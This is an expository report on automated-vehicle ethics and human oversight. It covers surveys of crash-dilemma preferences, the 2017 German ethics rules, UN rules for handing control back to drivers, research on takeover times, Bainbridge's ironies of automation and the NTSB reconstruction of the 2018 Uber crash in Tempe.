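A survey that asks which of two groups a self-driving car should save gives people no way to say that the car should not choose between them. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added a third answer, that the car should treat both groups equally. Paulo and colleagues report that when participants had only two answers, 96.1% wanted the car to save children over elderly people. With the third answer available, 22.2% wanted to save the children and 77.3% wanted equal treatment. The third answer was the only one that did not mention killing, so some people may have thought it meant nobody would die. Bigman and Gray reworded it for a second study, in which 38.8% wanted to save the young and 61.1% wanted equal treatment.

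The preference for saving more lives remained much stronger, at 81.6% in the reworded study. A majority therefore supported the rule in Bonnefon's surveys and opposed choosing by age.

Awad and colleagues replied with previously unpublished data. More than half a million visitors had been able to correct a summary of their own preferences with sliders, which included a neutral middle position. Nearly all moved at least one slider, but the strong preferences, including the one for the young, stayed strong. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made. They also point out that "treat equally" could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random, and that a car that chose at random would kill the larger group about half the time. Few people want that, so neither study shows how many would support equality if they knew what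 it involved.

Critics also object that the dilemmas are unrealistic because they specify with certainty who will die. Paulo and colleagues think this objection applies to most thought experiments in ethics, and see a possible defence in comparing people's answers to pairs of similar cases. That defence may justify the Moral Machine as a psychological study, but an engineer writing a rule for a real car must still decide what the car should do when there is a 60% chance that the object ahead is a person.

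A public preference might make a bad rule even if it were measured perfectly. Few people would defend a car that spared an executive because he was an executive, though the choices of millions of visitors showed that preference. But Awad and colleagues reasonably worry that expert recommendations will be useless if they stray too far from what the public thinks. Public preferences can show which rules people are likely to resist, but they don't determine which rules are right.

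In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) turned people's choices into a formula that a car could use. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students, and kept the data of 87 after attention checks. Each participant saw 24 pairs of possible actions, described by physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, the legality of the car's action and environmental damage.

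The car would first pick the option in the lower of two broad bands of physical harm. If both options fell in the same band, it would add up weights for the features of each option to give a score, *U*. The weights come from a statistical model of the participants' choices, in which the probability of choosing option A over option B is, leaving aside a small allowance for the order of the options,

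*P*(A) = *e*^*U*(A) / (*e*^*U*(A) + *e*^*U*(B)).

The final models predicted 63.8% of choices correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

The weights can lead to surprising results. For life-threatening situations, Gros and colleagues report a weight of −0.70 for a death, +0.46 for a severe injury and −1.87 for a serious breach of traffic law by the car. Suppose a car must either kill somebody while driving legally or severely injure somebody while seriously breaking the law, with everything else equal. The legal option scores −0.70 and the illegal one −1.41, so the formula favors the option that kills somebody. Yet every participant said that a car should always consider physical harm, and 21% said that it should never consider legality. The result may come from flawed estimates, since many of the weights were strongly correlated and the researchers later dropped or merged several of them.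 People who saw only the formula could not easily notice such a flaw.

Participants also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues see this as genuine moral disagreement, and suggest that future work might produce several formulas for groups with different values. Someone would still have to decide which group's formula to put in the car. The participants were students at one university, and a whole country may find it harder to agree.

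The way people are asked also affects their answers. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (2025), Gros and colleagues showed people traffic dilemmas as either plain drawings or 3D animations. Those who watched the animations put more weight on physical damage and the victim's vulnerability, and less on preserving the car. A vivid presentation may help people understand what is at stake or may only stir their emotions, but in both cases whoever chooses the presentation has some influence over the rule.

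### The German rules of 2017

Germany relied on experts instead. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister the year before, drew up 20 rules. Under them, a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. When it cannot avoid harming someone, it must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. That rules out three of the preferences that the Moral Machine measured, including the strong preference for sparing the young.

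The commission was less decisive about the number of victims. It considered an argument, much like the one for the town's rule, that programming cars to reduce the number of victims could be justified if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Such programming would then be in the interest even of the eventual victims, before anyone knew who they would be. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, or that riders have a duty to die for others. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them. The commission, whose fourteen experts met for most of a year, therefore left open much of what a compulsory ethics setting would have to specify.

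The commission also doubted that a rule made in advance can replace a driver's decision. Suppose a car on a hillside road comes upon children at play and can avoid them only by going over the cliff. A human driver may choose to risk his own life. If a programmer has chosen for him, the commission argues, the decision is imposed from outside, even if most people would think it right, and the driver no longer governs himself in a matter of life and death. Defenders of agreed rules can answer that a citizen who helped to make a rule governs herself by following it, as she does when she pays a tax she voted for. This answer is weaker for someone who voted against the rule, and the disagreement among the Dutch students suggests that many people would be in that position.

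The commission's rules let people keep the override. Everyone must be able to tell at any time whether a system is driverless or a driver is still accountable and can overrule it, and the car must record who was in control. Designers must make abrupt handovers in an emergency virtually unnecessary, and the car must be able to reach a safe condition without human help. If there is no time to hand over, control stays with the car. Drivers can take the wheel on an ordinary road, but the design does not rely on them in the last second before a crash. This suits the town's problem, because an override does the most damage to an agreed rule in that last second.

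Even so, the commission gives drivers considerable freedom at other times. It asks whether drivers have a duty to leave the driving to a safer machine, and answers that autonomy includes the freedom to make unreasonable choices, such as driving aggressively. In its view, no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom, and a democracy has to weigh the two. According to *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a TUM news article, the business ethicist Christoph Luetge, a member of the commission, opposes forcing anyone to give up control of their car. Freedom to drive aggressively is in tension with the commission's own rules, which call for balancing personal freedom against the safety of others.

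Whether society agreed on these rules is also debatable. The commission's members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of Germany's largest motoring club, the head of the consumer associations and an auxiliary bishop, but its membership list names nobody from an organisation for cyclists or pedestrians. It heard invited specialists and held no public vote. Elected politicians became involved afterwards. The government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to put the rules into effect, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The commission's report also paved the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, according to Kirchmair (2023) in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, though Paulo and colleagues still find the regulation of moral dilemmas ambiguous. Even so, Germany went further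 than most countries. In *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving*, Luetge (2017) knew of few cases, if any, in which a broadly composed committee of independent experts had written an ethics code before regulations were introduced.

### Cyclists, double yellow lines and other everyday conflicts

Many drivers get stuck behind a cyclist every week, but most will never have to choose between driving off a cliff and hitting a group of children. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts what would happen in the following everyday case, and why. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The other lane is empty, but a solid double yellow line forbids crossing into it.

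Five of the experts described the driver taking control to overtake. Some thought a driver afraid of being late would cross a double yellow line that the car would obey. The rule against crossing that line is about as firmly agreed as a traffic rule can be, yet the experts expected people to override the car to break it. The driver has plenty of time to decide here, unlike in the town's emergencies. The override therefore threatens agreed rules most where the stakes are fairly low and the opportunities frequent.

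Several experts wanted the car to cross the line by itself. They argued that following for too long can make the cyclist nervous and frustrate the drivers behind, who may then do something dangerous. Only one expert, who works on the law of automated vehicles, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Another pointed out that British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph in this situation. Because lawmakers had already written this exception into the rule, a sensible driver need not break it.

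Before showing the experts the case, Suryana and colleagues asked them what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories, from safety and legality to comfort and local custom. Nearly all the experts put safety first, and they often let safety or a steady flow of traffic override traffic law. But this ranking does not determine what the car should do, because some experts cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist and others as a reason to overtake. People who want rules that everyone accepts will have to agree on particular manoeuvres, such as how long a car may follow and how much room it must leave. The existing benchmark of a "competent and careful" human driver helps less here, because regulators apply it to dangers such as a vehicle cutting in, where everyone benefits if the car avoids a collision.

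These everyday rules also affect how often people use an override. One expert warned that passengers who feel unsafe or uncomfortable may step in, which can create danger. Passengers have less reason to take control when the car follows rules they find sensible. People who want an override therefore also benefit from good rules, and a regulator who has to allow overrides can reduce their use by removing rules that most drivers would break.

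Twelve of the 18 experts interviewed were academics, most of them from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. They predicted what drivers would do and did not observe it, so drivers they expected to take over may instead let the car drive and arrive a few minutes late. The interviews show that experts can disagree about a familiar rule, but not how many drivers would break it.

### Whether agreed rules make people more willing

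Kriebitz and colleagues (2022) describe the United Nations vehicle regulations, the laws of several American states and the German ethics code as attempts to build public trust in automated vehicles by setting collective standards. In the Texas survey described earlier, about three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport.

None of the studies in this section tested whether having a say in the rules makes anyone more willing to ride in a car, buy one or allow one on the road. Bonnefon and colleagues came closest, and in their sixth survey a common rule made people less willing to buy. But they tested only one, very demanding rule imposed by the government. The Moral Machine recorded whom people would spare, not whether they would ride in a car that followed the majority. Gros and colleagues leave to future work whether people accept the decisions their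 formula produces.

Letting people vote on traffic rules for automated vehicles may modestly increase acceptance. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people became much more willing to use a model when they could change its answers by just two points, so even a little influence may help. But those forecasters could see their own adjustment in the result, whereas a voter is one among millions and may be on the losing side.

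A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether agreed rules can replace an override. Researchers would describe the same car, with the same rules for overtaking cyclists and giving way to pedestrians, to three groups. They would tell one group that the manufacturer had written the rules and another that a citizens' assembly had, and would let the third discuss and vote on the rules themselves. Half of each group would read that passengers can take the wheel, and the other half that they cannot. If the people who had voted were nearly as willing to ride without an override as with one, agreed rules could replace the override for them. If they were much less willing to ride without one, having a say in the rules would not have been enough.

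## How a car hands control back to its driver

Any Level 3 car will sometimes reach a situation it was not designed to handle. The driver, who may have been reading a moment earlier, then has to work out what is wrong and take over.

### From the warning to manual control

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets out the handover step by step, starting when the car detects that it is nearing a limit. Some limits are known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route. Others, such as roadworks, heavy rain or missing lane markings, come up during the drive, and the car must alert the driver as soon as it detects one. It must also alert the driver to a fault in the system. If the car fails to detect a limit, for example because it mistakes a faded lane marking for a good one, it sends no alert, and a driver who is answering her mail has no reason to look up.

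The request combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and the car's screens stop showing whatever the driver was watching. The car cannot interrupt a handheld phone in this way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on handovers, cites a finding that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it.

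If the driver does not respond to the warning, the car must escalate it within four seconds and add a signal she can feel, such as a vibration. The car keeps driving in the meantime, perhaps more slowly. But a harsh alarm may startle her into moving the wheel before she has seen what is on the road.

The car also monitors the driver throughout the journey for signs that she can respond, such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls, and it asks her to take over if she seems unavailable. According to Liang and colleagues, cameras that track a driver's visual attention work less well when something blocks their view or the light is poor. A driver can also have her eyes open without taking in what she sees.

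The car gives up control once the driver does something it can treat as deliberate. While a request to take over is active, holding the wheel and looking at the road is enough. The automation then switches off. The car is not allowed to switch to a simpler mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, presumably because a driver could mistake that mode for the full system. Steering support may fade out gradually, and automatic emergency braking stays on. These checks show that the driver is holding the wheel and facing forwards, but she may still be unaware of other traffic, such as a motorcycle in the next lane.

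If the driver never responds to a takeover request, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request was issued. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop in the least dangerous place it can reach. That may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes by itself; otherwise it stops in its own lane. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. Once stopped, it stays there until somebody drives it away.

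The car may begin this manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, but it relies on the same brakes and steering as in normal driving, so the failure can also impair the manoeuvre. A car stopped in a motorway lane also endangers the people behind it, even with its lights flashing.

### A deliberate override and a knock of the wheel

A driver can also take over without being asked, so the car has to distinguish a deliberate override from an accidental one, such as a knee against the steering wheel. The United Nations regulation requires a steering input to exceed thresholds for both force and duration. This should rule out a hard but brief knock from a handbag and the light, sustained pressure of a resting hand.

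The threshold also has to vary with signs of the driver's attention, such as whether she is looking at the road or the mirrors. A car might accept a light pull from a driver watching the traffic but require a firmer one from a driver reaching for something on the back seat.

The off switch needs similar protection, for example a double press. If the driver brakes harder than the car, her input overrides the car's, but it does not switch the system off unless she is also holding the steering wheel. If her hands are off the wheel, the car keeps steering and issues a takeover request. Otherwise, if a driver braked hard while holding a laptop, nobody would be steering.

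These checks can show that the driver meant to move the wheel, but not that moving it was wise. A startled driver who misjudges a lorry and swerves away from it passes every check, because she pulls hard, keeps pulling and looks at the road. The regulation therefore allows the car to weaken or block an input that it predicts will cause an imminent collision. The car may also delay switching off automated driving during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. The driver's right to override "at any time", promised in the regulation's introduction, has exceptions in the last moments before a crash. These exceptions protect people only if the car has assessed the road correctly.

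### How far the car travels before it stops

The distance a car covers if nobody takes over is the distance it travels while waiting plus the distance it needs to brake:

distance = speed × waiting time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car travels 361 metres during a ten-second wait. Braking at 4 m/s², the most a car should normally aim for in a minimal risk manoeuvre under the regulation, takes another 163 metres, so the car stops about 524 metres and 19 seconds after the request. At 60 km/h it travels 167 metres while waiting and 35 while braking, or roughly 200 in all. The total is 2.6 times as long at 130 km/h, a little more than twice the speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

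For a known motorway exit, the car can request a handover 524 metres ahead or earlier. It may have less time for something its sensors must detect. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects roadworks 250 metres away and has to stop before them, braking at 4 m/s², it can wait only 2.4 seconds for the driver before it brakes. The highest speed at which it could wait the full ten seconds and still stop in time is 72 km/h.

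The car could instead start slowing at once. Steady braking at 2.6 m/s² would stop it just short of the roadworks in nearly 14 seconds, which leaves the driver her ten seconds. However, the traffic behind would have to cope with a car slowing for no visible reason. A faster car either needs better advance information or must start slowing before the driver has responded.

### How long drivers take

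Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, so just touching the wheel does not end it. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) counted an input as deliberate if it turned the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Later studies commonly use the same limits. Researchers use them to analyze data, and a production car may well require more before it returns control.

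In the experiment, 32 BMW employees worked on a tablet task in a simulator that drove at 120 km/h. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane five or seven seconds ahead, and the request to take over sounded.

Drivers given five seconds to take over first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With seven seconds, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65. Liang and colleagues report mean takeover times, combining both kinds of input, of 2.10 seconds for the shorter period and 2.89 for the longer one. Drivers with the longer period therefore used about 0.8 of their two extra seconds before they acted and had about 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre.

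Drivers take far longer to resume control when there is no urgency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitor the automation in a simulator, then asked them to take over when nothing was wrong. The simulated speed was 70 mph (113 km/h), according to EE World Online. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who were reading were slower and varied more.

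At 113 km/h, a car travels about 800 metres in the 25.7 seconds the slowest driver took to resume control. A car that waited only ten seconds would be braking or already stopped by then. But that driver was under no pressure and may have been finishing a paragraph of reading. The range of times shows how long people choose to take when nothing hurries them, which is relevant to a planned exit but much less so to an emergency.

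*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. In one of the fastest, participants only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. The slowest followed a request that counted down from 60 seconds. In studies that compared giving drivers more or less time to take over, those given more time took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over than the first. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

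Two members of that team, Martens and Zhang (2020), point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that average takeover times hide the drivers who matter most, since a collision usually involves someone unusually slow. Takeover times have a long tail of such drivers, which a common model of reaction explains. In this model, a driver gathers evidence that she must act and responds when she has enough. If she needs ten units and gathers five, four, three, two or one per second, she responds after 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 or 10 seconds. Each equal drop in the rate therefore adds more delay than the last. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of everyday driving on real roads, cites a review that considers such models the most promising account of takeovers and concludes that people respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies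 in manual driving.

It is uncertain how well simulator times transfer to the road. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used real cars. From 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real vehicles, Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the meta-analysis average. This difference doesn't show that drivers react faster in real cars, because people who supervise a car and expect it to make mistakes will react sooner than people who are reading, whether in a simulator or on the road.

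Taking over is also easier in many experiments than on a long motorway journey. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the takeover request comes 30 to 60 seconds after the automation starts driving. Participants in *When Context Dominates* (2026) go through a series of takeovers, so they know that something will happen, and by the second or third trial they have practised. A car owner may get her first sudden request after months of uneventful driving.

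### Fast takeovers and good ones

A driver can take over quickly but badly, for example by swerving blindly after one second. Researchers therefore measure the quality of a takeover as well as the takeover time, but they have not agreed on how to measure quality. Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators of takeover outcomes. The table explains some of the common ones.

| Measure of quality | What it captures | What it can miss |
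|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | The fewest seconds that remained before a crash if nobody had changed speed or course | Very hard braking can improve it while endangering the car behind |
| Maximum acceleration, sideways and lengthwise combined | How close the car came to losing its grip | Whether the driver looked before steering |
| Variation in lane position or steering angle | How steadily she held the car afterwards | Whether she chose the right lane |
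| Mirror and shoulder checks | Whether she looked for other traffic | Whether she understood what she saw |
| Ratings of workload and comfort | How the takeover felt to her | Danger that she did not notice |

By these measures, the drivers in the BMW simulator did badly. Gold and colleagues combined sideways and lengthwise acceleration into one figure, the square root of the sum of their squares. This figure averaged 6.81 m/s² with five seconds' notice and 5.67 with seven, against 2.89 and 1.78 for others who drove the same road manually without a warning. The difference between the five- and seven-second groups was not statistically significant. Most of those who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder, and the researchers concluded that a vehicle in the blind spot could have led to crashes in both groups. Three people with five seconds' notice stopped needlessly or swerved onto the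 hard shoulder.

After exclusions, the researchers compared only 28 automated drives with 13 manual ones, too few to put much weight on the exact figures. The result also depends on the simulated car leaving the driver to avoid the crash. A car that meets the United Nations regulation must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle by itself. At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in five seconds, which is enough distance to stop at a moderate 3.3 m/s². In a car that could do this, a driver who did nothing might be safer than one who grabbed the wheel after two seconds and swerved into the next lane. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how drivers act when hurried than of whether the car needed to hand over control.

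How much time a driver needs to take back control depends on what she has to do. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* notes that in simple traffic people can steady a car within a few seconds, while choices such as whether to change lanes benefit from a longer handover. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, tried to measure the quality of such choices. They asked 315 people how much they would gain or lose from each outcome when choosing a route, overtaking or avoiding a collision. They had smaller groups of 54 respond to advice from a simulated car and scored each choice by its gains and losses, weighted by how often the advice was right.

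Participants came close to the best possible score when they had more than 3.5 seconds to decide. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision, regardless of the car's advice. That habit may save lives when a crash is likely, but drivers who follow it gain little from the advice. The 3.5 seconds cover only the decision, so a driver who has to find the wheel first needs more time.

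In the simulator study *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who knew more about what was happening around the car responded faster when taking back control, especially in their reflex movements. How well they then drove depended more on their spare mental capacity than on this awareness. A display that keeps a busy driver informed about the traffic might therefore speed up her response without improving her driving much.

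### How much notice to give

Liang and colleagues calculate the time budget by adding a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre to the takeover time that the car predicts for the individual driver. From the budgets that earlier studies recommended, they derive an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. The total, about 8.7 seconds, is a little less than the ten-second wait in the regulation. But researchers still often test budgets of seven seconds, as *Adaptive Time Budgets* does at 100 km/h.

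The review finds that takeovers improve as the time budget grows past what a driver needs, but get worse when it becomes needlessly long, because drivers become less alert and begin to doubt the warning. One study it cites judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. In another, older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Liang and colleagues therefore want the time budget to adapt to what the car can detect about the driver's hands, eyes and surroundings. The difficulty is again the long tail, because a prediction that is right on average will be far too short for some people, and a buffer long enough for them will seem slow to everyone else. Prediction also doesn't help if the sensors detect the problem too late, as with the roadworks at 250 metres.

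### Sound, vibration and light

A dashboard light works only if the driver is looking near it, while a sound or a vibrating seat can alert someone who is looking at a tablet. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, adding sound or using vibration cut takeover time by 1.41 seconds compared with a visual warning alone, but each comparison drew on five or fewer studies, which is less evidence than one would expect.

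An experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), summarised by Liang and colleagues, found smaller differences. These are its average takeover times, in seconds, for drivers talking on the phone or watching a video.

| Warning | Phone conversation | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration only | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound only | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
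| Vibration and sound | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Two signals did better than one in both columns, but adding a third had no clear benefit. Times within each condition varied by about a second, so most of these gaps are small compared with the differences between drivers. A driver who misses the sound under loud music may still feel the vibration, an advantage of combining signals that the averages do not show. Vibration needs special hardware, usually in the seat. A spoken request can tell the driver what to do, as in *When Context Dominates*, where a voice asks participants to take control, but a sentence takes longer to deliver than a beep.

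### Phones, tiredness and sleep

Holding a device delays a driver's takeover more than looking at one. Comparing conditions within the same studies, Zhang and colleagues found that a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the takeover, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels about 48 metres. A hands-free visual task added only 0.29 seconds. A driver holding a phone has to put it somewhere before she can steer, and people seem reluctant to drop it.

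In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), a phone conversation delayed young drivers' takeovers by less than a fifth of a second, while dense traffic delayed them by nearly a second. In light traffic, the drivers took over after 2.58 seconds when they were doing nothing else and after 2.76 seconds when they were on the phone. In dense traffic, the times were 3.52 and 3.66 seconds. A conversation can still use up the spare mental capacity that drivers need to take over well, which takeover time does not measure.

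Evidence on tired drivers is weaker. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, an exhaustion that can also come from monotony or hard mental work. A fatigued driver may be wide awake and still slow to grasp what is happening. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their statistical model because studies often did not record it. In a handful of experiments, drivers whose eyes were closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers. This probably understates the effect of sleep, since drivers told to close their eyes are awake and waiting for the signal.

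A sleeping driver may wake only when the warning escalates, perhaps six seconds before the car begins its manoeuvre. If she grabs the wheel and faces the road, the car can hand control to her even if she is confused. If she stays asleep, the car slows down and stops. If the car could tell that she had just woken, it might do better to keep control until it stopped, but the ordinary check of hands and gaze does not distinguish her from a driver who was awake all along.

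## Why human supervisors intervene late, wrongly or not at all

When a Level 3 car reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over, and most drivers who are awake respond within seconds. A Level 2 car often gives no signal because it has not detected the problem, so the driver must already be watching when the mistake happens. Safety operators, who sit at the wheel of experimental self-driving cars, have the same monitoring job. People do it badly, for reasons a British psychologist set out in 1983.

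### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) deals mainly with industrial plants run from control rooms. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable. But they leave the operators whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A novice makes it swing above and below the target. After monitoring for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and he will find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over when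 something has gone wrong. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which the next generation would never acquire.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time and acts on very little information.

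If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

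Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to cars. Most owners still drive themselves on ordinary streets, so they get the regular manual practice that she wanted plant operators to have in each shift. They lose less skill than an operator who only monitors, though someone who learns to drive in a car that steers itself may never gain that skill. Lack of time is the greater problem, because many dangers on the road develop within seconds. Bainbridge thought that automation must respond reliably by itself to failures that develop that fast, and that nobody should build a plant that cannot do this if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

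She nevertheless expected people to remain part of automated systems, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. The surveys of drivers suggest that she was right about the public. Designers also find it hard to replace people's ability to adapt. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to the engineers who try to eliminate variation in human performance. It argues that their training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt.

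### Losing attention and losing track

Vigilance decline is the loss of attention that sets in when someone watches for a rare event. Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth (1950) as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. She inferred that monitoring has to be automated with an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving, since more happens on a motorway than on a dial, but a Level 2 driver also sees very little that requires her to act.

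Overtrust means relying on automation more than its performance justifies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied people who drove for a month with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do something else with their hands and eyes than when driving unassisted. The study shows that drivers rely on the system, but not how much reliance is too much, because a driver who glances at her phone on an empty road may be judging the risk correctly.

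Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about what the automation is currently doing. Some Level 2 systems keep centring the car in its lane while the driver steers a little, for example around a pothole, whereas others stop. IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners of cars from Ford and Nissan, whose systems kept steering in this situation, and from Tesla and General Motors, whose systems stopped. Most owners believed that their own car kept steering, whether or not it did, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. A Tesla owner with this belief could steer around the pothole and then relax her grip, unaware that the car had stopped steering. The survey recorded what owners believed when they were not driving, and some of them may notice the difference once they feel the wheel.

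A supervisor is out of the loop when she has lost track of what the car and the traffic around it are doing. The BMW simulator drivers who took over within a few seconds but changed lanes without looking over their shoulders were probably out of the loop. The safety operator in the Tempe crash had about one second to regain awareness of the car and its surroundings.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before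 setting off.

| Seconds before impact | What the automation did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down at the console |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classed her as a vehicle outside its path | Was looking down |
| 5.2 | Registered an unknown, stationary object by lidar, a laser scanner | Was looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and between predicting that the object was stationary and that it was moving along the next lane | Was looking down |
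| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Was looking down |
| 1.5 | Registered an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised that she was in its path and that it could no longer steer around her, and held back from braking for one second | Was looking down |
| About 1 | Was still holding back from braking | Looked up |
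| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Began to steer left |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car detected the pedestrian in time but repeatedly failed to predict her path. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from that speed, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

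Uber's software then did nothing for a second because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. Uber relied on the operator to recognise the danger and act in that time, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, the software was still not designed to brake hard if doing so could only soften the collision, not prevent it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system drove. It expected operators to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, so their interventions were late by design.

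An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who took two seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed would have needed about 62 metres to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

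Recordings show that she looked down towards the console for almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34% of the time. In the last three minutes she did so 23 times. Her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came only about a quarter of an hour into the drive, on the same road where the crash later happened, so vigilance decline alone does not explain her inattention. Test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB considered her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, its term for what happens when people stop checking a system they have come to trust.

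About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator that its automation was switching off, and she took the wheel three seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but her job was to notice dangers that the car did not alert her to. The tablet in front of her showed the route and the car's movement, so she could not see that the software was failing. Bainbridge had warned designers against automation failures that operators cannot observe.

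After the crash, Uber made the car depend less on its supervisor. It kept the Volvo's safety systems switched on while its own system drove, and its software now retains an object's movement history when it reclassifies the object. The software also brakes as hard as it is allowed to, even if that can only reduce the force of a collision.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the recall

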